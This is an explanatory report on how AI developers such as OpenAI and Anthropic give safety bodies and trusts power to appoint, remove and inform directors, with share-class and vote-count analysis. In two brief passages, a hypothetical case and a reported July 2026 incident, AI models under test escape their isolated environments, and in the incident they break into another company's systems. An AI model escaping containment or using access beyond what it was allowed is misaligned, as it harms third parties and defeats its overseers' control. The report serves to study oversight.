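# Shared directors and appointment rights between AI developers and safety bodies

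## How a board seat can tie an AI developer to a safety body

Some companies that build advanced AI give a separate organisation, whose mission is to keep the technology safe or to serve the public, a role in choosing or monitoring their directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group PBC, which develops ChatGPT and its underlying models. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust whose trustees own no stake in the company elects a majority of the directors. In this report, "developer" means the company that builds and sells the models, and "safety body" means the legally separate organisation or trust with the public mission. How much the safety body gains from this arrangement depends largely on basic company law.

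### What a board does and whom it answers to

A corporation's board of directors chooses the chief executive, supervises the leadership team and can replace it. The managers hire the staff and run the business from day to day. Most outside directors have other jobs and meet a handful of times a year, so what they know about the company comes mostly from its managers.

When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it explained that by default only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares too. A director who held back a profitable product to protect the public would have to answer to the stockholders who lost money, and the public would have no vote.

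Directors also owe fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide attentively. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own and those of any other organisation. Directors owe these duties regardless of who appointed them, so a director whom a safety body appoints to a developer's board owes them to the developer and cannot simply follow the safety body's instructions. A dual director, who sits on both boards, owes these duties to both organisations.

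A director's duty of loyalty varies with the kind of organisation. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and its directors serve its mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the restructuring agreements that OpenAI made with California and Delaware in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. State attorneys general police nonprofit boards because the public is in no position to do so.

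OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with stockholders. A PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit written into its charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and staff of two advocacy groups, points out that the directors strike this balance themselves and that only stockholders can sue them if they strike it badly. Anthropic also complained that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them accountable to anyone who holds that interest. Under OpenAI Group's charter, unlike an ordinary PBC's, directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

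In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust, the least familiar of these forms, has a goal instead of beneficiaries. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes one that they helped design as outside lawyers for the company. Its trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of those it affects. Because there are no beneficiaries to sue, the trust agreement lets the company, and groups of large and long-standing stockholders, enforce the terms. Giving stockholders this power is slightly odd, because the trust exists to offset their influence.

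### Four ties and what passes along them

An appointment right is a legal right to choose one or more directors of another organisation. The holder chooses who casts those directors' votes, but does not automatically gain their loyalty or access to their information. If the safety body also holds removal power, the right to dismiss a director before the term ends, the appointee has a reason to keep listening to it after the appointment. Anthropic describes its trust as "a different kind of stockholder", an apt comparison because the trustees elect directors as investors would, but with other considerations in mind.

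A shared director has one vote on each board and learns a great deal about both organizations. The duty of loyalty normally includes keeping confidences, which can limit what the director may tell the other board. The director can raise the safety body's concerns at the developer, but can also speak and vote for the developer's interests at the safety body.

A safety body doesn't need a seat on the developer's board if it has a committee of its own members whose decisions the developer must follow. The leading example is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can require safety measures and halt releases. Members who sit only on the safety body's board have undivided loyalty, but they depend on the developer for the information behind their decisions.

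A board observer attends meetings and reads the board's papers but cannot vote, so this tie provides only information. The observer does not owe the developer a director's duties, and so has less of a problem with divided loyalty. The California agreement gives the chair of the SSC unusually broad observer rights. He may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the board regularly receives, plus anything else on safety that reaches it. His right to information covers only what managers have shown the board.

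### How far outside is the safety body?

Bodies called "external" to a developer vary widely in how separate they are from it. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2015, is the legal parent of the for-profit business it set up in 2019, and the two are closely tied through directors and money. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards, and its stake in the company was 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed.

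Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their own successors, though they must consult the company first. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the company created the trust and set its terms.

A developer may also give a board seat to someone who works at an unrelated institute. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Inside Philanthropy's profile of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. Carnegie Mellon has no right to that seat and could not send a replacement if he gave it up. He brings his own expertise and reputation, but not his university's authority. Much the same is true of Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with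 human interests. The Foundation added him to its board and to the SSC in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was one of the LTBT's first five trustees in 2023. Few people have the right knowledge, and most of them have some prior connection to the companies they oversee.

### The reason for such ties, and the doubt

Anthropic bases its case on externalities, the effects of a deal on people who had no part in it. The general public, unlike customers, workers and suppliers, mostly cannot bargain with a company over terms. Anthropic thinks that AI may produce externalities of unprecedented size, from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole, before laws and norms catch up. The larger these externalities get, the less it trusts a board that answers only to stockholders. It does not expect the trust to meddle in ordinary business. As an example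 of the trust's role, Anthropic describes making sure that leaders have reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks when they might otherwise race to be first to market.

OpenAI says it puts the same people on both boards so that the mission and commercial success advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance". Critics worry that two boards made up of the same people will never disagree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Not For Private Gain argued that if directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless". The group added that the power would then mostly strengthen the sitting directors against big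 stockholders such as Microsoft.

Weissman's version is too strong, because the Foundation's powers do get used. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return, and he was back in five days. More recently, Kolter testified in court that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports this testimony but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the requests were made. It is much less certain that the Foundation's powers would hold in a dispute over something the company badly wanted, and the 2023 episode is not encouraging.

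In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, who sits on a board matters little until outsiders can see what the board has done.

### A developer with seven directors

In an invented case, a developer's board has seven directors, so a motion needs four votes to pass. Its safety body's board has five members, so a motion there needs three. Managers can release models without approval from the developer's board, but the board can stop them. Six weeks before a planned release, a model under test breaks out of its isolated environment and gets onto the internet. The table shows what the safety body can do in response under each tie. The committee in the last row has three members, all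 from the safety body.

| Tie | Can it stop the release? | Can it dismiss the chief executive? | Will it learn of the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared director | Only with three more votes | Only with three more votes | If managers tell the board, and the director is free to pass it on |
| Four appointed directors | Yes, if all four agree | Yes, if all four agree | The four will, if managers tell the board; the safety body needs its own right to be told |
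| One observer | No | No | If managers tell the board, and confidentiality terms let the observer pass it on |
| Committee veto | Yes, with two votes out of three | No | Only if the developer has to report to it |

The four appointed directors formally control the board, but only by one vote. If one of them sides with the managers, a motion to stop a release fails by three to four. If one is recused because of a conflict of interest, the vote can tie at three all, and the release goes ahead because a tied motion fails. The default therefore matters about as much as the number of seats. If every release needed the board's approval, the same tie would block it.

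The safety body could also replace an appointee who disappoints it. Three of its five members could decide this, so three people could in principle change the majority on the board of a company they do not run. They would still have to find a willing successor and get the board to meet within six weeks, and the successor, like every other director, would owe duties to the developer.

The committee is quicker, because two people can stop the release that afternoon if they know of a reason to. But its veto over releases gives it no control over training and testing, when there may be nothing to veto. An observer can follow that earlier work but cannot block a release, so the two ties work best together, with the committee's chair attending the developer's board meetings as an observer.

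Every answer in the last column depends on what managers tell the board, and sometimes the managers do not know either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and there is no public record of whether the SSC had heard about earlier escapes. No arrangement of board seats would have helped during that week, because managers did not yet know that there was anything to report.

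### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

The OpenAI Foundation holds Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and a power to remove them. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman and the chair, Bret Taylor, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. In September, Christiano was appointed only to the Foundation's board and, like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer at the company. His appointment brought the number of Foundation-only directors to two. Delaware's attorney general had set that number as the minimum for the end of the first year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

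Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a single Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold another special share through a company of their own. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, so public investors cannot outvote them. In October the trust had four of a possible five trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs it, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Stubbs was the newest, and UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reports that he filled one of two vacancies.

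According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and can only elect and remove the directors who could. Anthropic's safety and risk committee is part of the company's own board. Its members in October, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

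## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors

The LTBT's trustees influence Anthropic by appointing directors, who in turn appoint the chief executive. Some influence is lost at each step because the people making an appointment cannot give orders to the person they appoint.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees and has had no vote on trustees since. The sitting trustees fill vacancies themselves. Morley and colleagues compare this to a nonprofit hospital, where the directors also fill vacancies among themselves. The trustees must consider the views of Anthropic's directors and chief executive but need not follow them.

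Trustees serve one-year terms, and the other trustees decide whether to renew them, so each trustee regularly has to satisfy their peers. Because managers don't make that decision, a trustee who annoys them has little to fear as long as the other trustees are content. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) reports that trustees have no financial stake in the company and are paid only for their time.

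Turnover among the trustees has been high. Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security, joined in June 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined on July 9, 2026, Neil Buddy Shah was the only one of the original five still serving. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). That left three trustees out of five until Chris Stubbs joined on October 21.

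Those two months were important because Anthropic was settling the rules it would follow as a public company. In June it had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, and in September it amended its charter. Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke were the only trustees during this period, and Bernanke had joined in July.

### One share and the seats it fills

The trustees' power over the board comes from a special class of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on October 26 to sell shares to the public, explains that Class T stock carries the right to elect and remove the "Class T directors". These directors fill a majority of the board's seats. The stock has no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally, and no claim on the company's money.

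The trust used to own 1,000 Class T shares. The September amendment merged them into one, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. This did not change the trust's power, because the trustees vote their stock as a unit.

Anthropic divides the seats on its board by class of stock. Only holders of Class T stock vote on Class T seats, and the trust owns the only Class T share. The trust therefore elects those directors alone, however many ordinary shares a founder or investor owns. At most companies, by contrast, every stockholder votes on every director, and whoever has the most shares wins.

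The public and Anthropic's co-founders elect the other directors. The public's Class A stock has one vote per share, and the co-founders hold a special share, called Class F, through Founder LLC. The Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. A majority of the co-founders decides how to vote it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and each of them has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of the seven co-founders can therefore choose these directors, even if the other three and every public investor want someone else.

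Two other classes of stock have little bearing on the choice of directors. Anthropic's Class N stock, which is unrelated to OpenAI's Class N stock, goes mainly to business partners and has no vote except where the law requires one. Class E stock goes to employees and carries a vote only on certain matters.

Once elected, a Class T director has one vote, the same as every other director, when the board decides whether to hold back a model, approve a deal or replace the chief executive. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it cited whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of a decision in which the board may weigh effects on the public against stockholders' returns. The trust cannot tell its directors how to weigh them, so its influence depends on having chosen people with good judgment who know that the trustees are watching.

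### What the trust can do besides electing

The trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, direct Anthropic's staff or stop a release themselves. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trustees do not control everyday decisions. If they dislike what the board is doing, they have to go to the effort of removing directors, he says.

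The trustees have some rights that do not depend on an election. Anthropic's charter requires it to warn the trust before taking certain major steps. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trust cannot veto either, but a warning a month before a deal closes would give the trustees time to talk to their directors or replace one. A warning the night before would be of little use.

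A separate agreement lets trustees ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse if, for example, it needs to protect customers' confidential information, or if the effort would be clearly unreasonable and far greater than the benefit. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic said the trust also advises the board and the company's leaders on how to get the most from advanced AI and reduce its risks.

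Some of this advisory work is set out in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for adding safeguards as its models become more dangerous. The October 2024 version required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy. Before deploying a model that had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the trust. The trustees could object, but the company did not need their consent.

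The trust can learn a lot and say what it likes, but if it can't persuade the managers, it has to rely on the directors.

### From one seat to a majority and back

Anthropic first planned for the trust in 2021, when it wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into its first large investment round, with the first election of a director due no earlier than 2023. In the meantime, it had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design. When it closed its third large round (the Series C) in 2023, it created the Class T stock and gave the new trust a growing share of the board seats.

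The board had five members at that time. The trust would elect one, then two, then three of them as certain dates passed or the company raised certain sums, giving it a majority within four years. Anthropic said it was going slowly because the structure was an experiment that might need correcting, and because a young company may work best with few parties to satisfy. The slow start also meant that the trust had the least power while the company was forming its habits.

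The first director appointed by the trust, Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data software company Confluent, joined the board in May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025, and Chris Liddell in February 2026. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. The board had grown to seven by then, so a majority required four seats instead of three.

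Outsiders had trouble checking this count, partly because Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment without saying who had appointed him. The table lists the board members as of April.

| Director | Who chose the director | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Common stockholders | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | Common stockholders | Co-founder and president |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred stockholders (investors) | Venture investor |
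| Jay Kreps | The trust | Software founder |
| Reed Hastings | The trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | The trust, by elimination | Former White House official |
| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | Chief executive of Novartis |

loops placed Liddell by working through the charter, which reserved two seats for common stockholders and one for investors. Anthropic's own announcement leads to the same answer. A majority of seven is four, and without Liddell the trust would have had only three. The claim of a majority was correct when Anthropic made it.

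The trust's directors lost their majority about a month later, when Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the stockholders. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, decide tied votes, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote.

The seat was still empty on October 7, when loops complained that the trust should "really get on filling that vacant seat". Only the trust could fill it, and it did not need permission. There may have been good reasons for the delay, such as a long search or candidates waiting to see the terms of the listing. Still, the delay left the trust without its majority for at least five months, while the company was rewriting its charter. An appointment right gives its holder little influence while the seat is empty, and at Anthropic the vacancy also strengthened the chief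 executive.

### The seventh seat

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Most accounts of the new structure give the trust four of seven board seats, or simply a majority, but one of those four seats is conditional.

The cover of Anthropic's prospectus says that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, but does not state the condition on that authority. According to La Nación, the trust elects three directors by itself, and stockholders elect another three, with the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote deciding the result. The trust nominates the seventh director, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the newspaper expects the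 founders to control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus for the newsletter thezvi, likewise describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest.

The trust's power over the board legally allows a founder to sit on the nominating committee, which limits that power. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder has most of the voting power over the choice of directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls a majority of the board, and that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee.

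Outside investors also lost influence over the board. In 2023 Anthropic created a seat for investors alongside the trust's, so that the board would always hear from them directly. Until the listing, preferred stockholders filled that seat, and they elected Razavi to it. The founders' share now carries a majority of the votes for all three stockholder seats, so investors can no longer put anyone on the board against the founders' wishes, even if they own most of the company.

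If Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan hold the three seats that the trust fills alone, the conditional seat is the one Kreps left. In that case, the trust could have chosen his successor alone at any time between May and the listing, but has needed the committee's agreement since the listing.

The founders' advantage ends when the Class F share lapses, which happens once most of the co-founders have gone. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he also expects the most important decisions about AI to come well before that.

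### Counting the votes

If the three directors whom the trust elects alone wanted to delay a model and the three whom stockholders elect wanted to release it, the seventh director would decide the vote, four to three. If the seventh voted for release, the trustees might want to replace that director, but they would need the nominating committee's permission.

The board can split evenly when the seventh director is absent or recused, or when the seat is vacant. Under the charter in force before the listing, Amodei would win a three-to-three vote whether he supported or opposed the motion. He could defeat a motion to delay a model, for example, or pass his own motion to approve a large contract that the trust's directors opposed.

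If the charter that took effect with the listing keeps this rule, management can win a vote with only three seats when another seat is vacant. If the charter drops the rule, a tied motion fails, and the trust's three directors could block anything that needs board approval, such as a merger, but not a release that managers can make on their own.

In a vote to dismiss Amodei, his conflict of interest would prevent him from using a casting vote to save his job, but a three-to-three tie would defeat the motion anyway. If he could not vote at all, the trust's three directors would win three to two with the seventh seat empty, but a seventh director loyal to management would make the vote three to three, and he would stay.

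These counts assume two blocs that each vote together, but real boards rarely split that way. Razavi is an investor and might vote against the founders on something that threatened the company's value. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have no obligation to vote together. The trust needs all three of them and the seventh director, so losing any one of those four votes would defeat it.

For the seventh seat, the founders can reject the trust's nominees but cannot nominate anyone themselves, so the likely result is a director acceptable to both. The trust's bargaining power depends on the rule for tied board votes. If the chief executive breaks ties, the founders lose little by rejecting successive candidates, and the trustees are under pressure to nominate someone the founders will accept. If tied motions fail, an empty seat causes difficulty for both sides.

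The trust is therefore better described as having three seats and a share in the choice of a fourth than as having a majority. Three directors can demand information, put a safety question on the agenda and make their disagreement known, but to overrule the founders they need help from someone whom the founders had a chance to reject. Gadinis made a similar point about removing directors when he warned that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board.

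### A safety body or a governance body?

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic would dispute that it is not an AI safety body. It lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise it wants in trustees, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise.

The first five trustees fitted this list fairly well. Paul Christiano was a leading researcher on AI alignment, the trust's central technical concern, and the only one of the five who had made a career of it. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long history in national security. Shah and Kanika Bahl led global health and development charities, and Zach Robinson was the interim head of Effective Ventures US, another nonprofit.

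By October 2026 none of the four did. Shah still ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others came from foreign policy, economics and physics. The reasons given for the recent choices are sensible but mostly concern other things. Anthropic (2026) explained Bernanke's appointment by citing the effects AI may have on workers and economies, and quoted Daniela Amodei on how his judgment would help the company anticipate them. In explaining Cuéllar's appointment, Shah stressed law, governance and AI's role in competition between nations.

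Stubbs comes closest to a technical appointment. He helped show that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology. Daniela Amodei praised him for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom", a good quality in someone who may have to read an alarming test result. His experience with AI is mostly as a user. He works with AI tools in his research and has written about how hard it is to reproduce results when a model gives different answers to the same question. At Harvard he advised the Faculty of Arts and Sciences on generative AI and helped its members get access to models including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026).

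The directors come mainly from business. All four of the trust's choices had been senior executives or officials, and none was a safety researcher. Narasimhan has the strongest claim to relevant experience, since he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry where regulators can refuse a product. When he joined, Daniela Amodei described the task at both his company and Anthropic as getting powerful technology to people "safely and at scale". Shah described the job more broadly, saying he wanted directors who would balance Anthropic's commitments to its stockholders with its public mission.

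Mowshowitz is right about the record of appointments, but it is harder to say whether the pattern is a fault. The trust's main power is to choose people, and a trustee who has run large institutions may be better at this than one who has spent years studying neural networks. Directors must be willing to stop something profitable, and a famous former central banker or the co-founder of Netflix has little to lose by annoying Anthropic. People from outside the field are also less likely to have friends, former employers or shares in it.

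When the evidence is technical and disputed, a director who cannot judge whether a test for dangerous behavior was any good has to rely on somebody who can. Dario Amodei is the only director who has made a career of AI research, and the board supervises his decisions. The trustees face a similar difficulty, since they have to decide whether their directors asked the right questions. One expert on each body would not settle every argument, but the other members would have someone to ask who does not work for the company.

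In October, the trust and the board each had one vacancy. The trustees could fill the trust's vacancy without anyone's consent.

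## Removing directors and rewriting the rules

An appointment right is worth little if someone else can dismiss the new director or abolish the right. Suppose a safety body appoints four of a developer's seven directors, but the stockholders can dismiss any director by majority vote. The safety body appoints a cautious director in March, and the stockholders dismiss her in April. After one or two dismissals, the safety body will probably start choosing people the stockholders will accept, and the dismissals will stop. To an outsider, it would look as though the safety body appointed directors freely and the stockholders never interfered.

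Abolishing a safety body's right to appoint directors is more thorough than dismissing the directors it appoints. Stockholders who dismiss a director have to dismiss the replacement too, whereas a single amendment to the company's charter can leave the safety body with no seats to fill.

### Delaware's rule on dismissal

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 141(k) of the state's General Corporation Law generally allows the holders of a majority of the shares that can vote in director elections to remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. Directors cannot remove one another. A board can fire the chief executive, but removing that person from the board ordinarily requires a stockholder vote.

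If the charter gives one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, however, only that class votes on dismissing them without cause. A safety body that owns the whole class is fairly secure, because nobody else can dismiss its appointees unless they have done something seriously wrong.

When directors serve staggered terms, with only some seats up for election each year, stockholders can dismiss a director only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Anthropic's board will switch to staggered terms once the founders' special share lapses. The trustees will then be unable to dismiss a director merely for losing their confidence, unless the charter makes an exception for the trust.

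For now, the trust can remove its own directors, subject to the condition on the seventh seat, and the founders, who hold a majority of the vote, decide whether to remove the rest. The prospectus warns investors that the structure could make it harder for stockholders to vote out directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

### Who can dismiss OpenAI Group's directors

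The OpenAI Foundation holds the Class N stock and alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors. Under Delaware's default rule, it alone could also remove them without cause, but OpenAI Group's charter departs from that rule in favor of the other stockholders.

The restructuring agreements contain a hint of this. The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, but only the "power and authority" to remove them. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, a hostile commentary on the restructuring, treats both powers as exclusive.

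Not For Private Gain found that Article V of the certificate of incorporation OpenAI Group filed with Delaware also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. However, stockholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

A two-thirds vote is hard to reach when one opponent holds 26 percent of the stock, as the Foundation did after the restructuring. If the Foundation opposed a removal, about 90 percent of the other shares would have to favor it (66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points), assuming one vote per share and counting absent stockholders as opposed. Microsoft owned about 27 percent at the time, so nobody could have removed a director over the Foundation's objection without Microsoft's support.

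The required fraction of the stock the Foundation doesn't hold is two thirds divided by (1 − *f*), where *f* is the Foundation's stake. This fraction falls as the stake shrinks, which happens whenever the company issues new shares to others.

| Foundation's stake | Share of all other stock needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| More than 33.3% | Impossible |
| 26% | 90% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 15% | 78% |
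| 10% | 74% |
| 5% | 70% |

Dilution would reduce the Foundation's stake slowly, since OpenAI Group would have to issue new shares equal to 30 percent of its existing shares to bring that stake from 26 percent to 20. A smaller change may come from OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not explained where its own 5 percent would come from. If OpenAI Group issued new shares, the Foundation's stake would fall to 24.7 percent and the bar to 89 percent. If the Foundation gave up its own shares instead, its stake would fall to 21 percent and the bar to 84 percent.

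The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. If the new shares lifted its stake from 26 percent to above a third of the stock, it could block any removal by itself. That would take about 11 new shares for every 100 in existence. The warrant does not protect directors from removal in the near term because of the 15-year condition.

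### How long it would take to clear the board

OpenAI Group's board has about nine members, so the stockholders can remove three in any twelve months. If they removed three on the first day, they would have to wait a year to bring the total to five, a majority, and another year to remove the last of the original directors.

By then they would have achieved little, because the Foundation names every replacement. An investor who bought every share except the Foundation's could dismiss three directors a year but never appoint one. That makes the arrangement a strong defense against a takeover, which may have been part of its purpose. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit, and suggested that the company might want to fend off an unsolicited bid.

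Stockholders cannot appoint a director who cares more about revenue, but if enough of them agree, they can remove one who keeps voting to delay products. Not For Private Gain objects to the power for this reason, but accepts that the cap prevents the worst abuse. Without the cap, stockholders could dismiss each of the Foundation's appointees as soon as they joined the board.

The cap gives less protection when the board is closely divided. If five of nine directors want to hold back a model and four want to release it, removing one of the five produces a tie. Removing three leaves the supporters of release ahead four to two. The Foundation can restore the majority by appointing replacements, but it has to find them first, and Anthropic's trust left a seat empty for at least five months.

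The Foundation can remove a director much more easily than the stockholders can. Its board only needs to vote, whereas stockholders must organise a campaign among investors with different interests.

### Dismissing the chief executive

OpenAI has also made its chief executive harder to dismiss. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors, according to an analysis by David Schizer reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough, as it was in November 2023. Schizer, a Columbia law professor, was an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

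Altman is the only employee on the board. On a board of nine, the other eight directors vote on his dismissal and six must agree, so any three can block it.

The Foundation could get around this by replacing a director. Suppose that five of the eight want to dismiss Altman, one short of the number they need. The Foundation's board consists of all nine company directors plus Kolter and Christiano. If those two side with the five, they have seven of its eleven votes and can replace one of Altman's supporters on the company's board with someone who will provide the sixth vote.

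It would work even with only four of the eight in favor, because those four and the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board make six, a bare majority of eleven. The Foundation would then have to replace two company directors instead of one. The two Foundation-only directors can therefore decide a question they have no vote on at the company. This assumes that people vote the same way on both boards and that nobody steps aside because of a conflict of interest. Firing somebody this way would also be slow and very public. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* argued that the Foundation should have had the power to appoint or fire the chief executive directly.

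### What the company cannot change by itself

OpenAI's stockholders can remove directors, but they cannot vote away the Foundation's right to appoint them. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of the charter that contains the mission;
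- agree to or complete a sale of material assets, or a deal that the charter treats as a liquidation;
- issue more Class N stock;
- issue or create other stock that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B stock;
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that would "disproportionately and adversely" affect the Class N holder.

Without the restrictions on new stock, the company could leave the Foundation's stock unchanged and create another class with more votes.

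The exception for Class B stock is more puzzling. OpenAI Group may issue it to pay for acquisitions, and may authorise more of it, without the Foundation's approval. Class B stock would not need an exemption from a rule about voting stock unless it carried some kind of vote on directors, perhaps only the two-thirds vote on removal. If it does carry one, the company can dilute the Foundation through acquisitions without its consent, but needs that consent to sell Class B shares for cash. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* reads the clause differently, taking it to mean that Class B stock cannot carry a vote.

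The protection against harmful amendments is also limited to changes that hurt the Class N holder disproportionately, so it may not cover a change that affects every stockholder alike. A possible example is raising the vote required to dismiss the chief executive. This would make the Foundation's appointees less able to act, but the company could argue that it leaves the Class N stock's own rights unchanged.

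All these protections end if the Foundation's board decides to give up its Class N stock. A company that wanted to be free of the Foundation would therefore have to persuade a board made up mostly of the company's own directors. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* considers the protections about as sturdy as anyone could reasonably hope for, but asks what would happen if Altman wanted the Class N stock gone. It expects constant pressure on a nonprofit whose control is out of proportion to its financial stake. The Foundation would at least have to notify California's attorney general before agreeing to weaken its rights.

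### What a stock market listing could alter

OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. As of September 2026, the company had not amended its charter since the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had taken any of the six steps without approval. The group wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers after a listing, and wants the Foundation to publish any approvals it gives.

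A listing would do little to change the threshold for removing a director. If OpenAI Group sold new shares equal to a tenth of those in existence, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26 percent to 23.6 percent, and the threshold would fall from 90 percent to 87 percent. Removing a director might even become harder in practice, since many small investors never vote, whereas before a listing a few large investors can agree on a removal among themselves.

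The greater risk is that the Foundation will agree to new rules. Companies usually rewrite their charters before they list, and bankers may argue that investors will pay more for a simpler structure. The Foundation's stake was worth nearly $200 billion in September, so the Foundation would gain a lot from a higher share price. It could refuse to give up any of its powers, but most of the directors making that decision would also be planning the listing.

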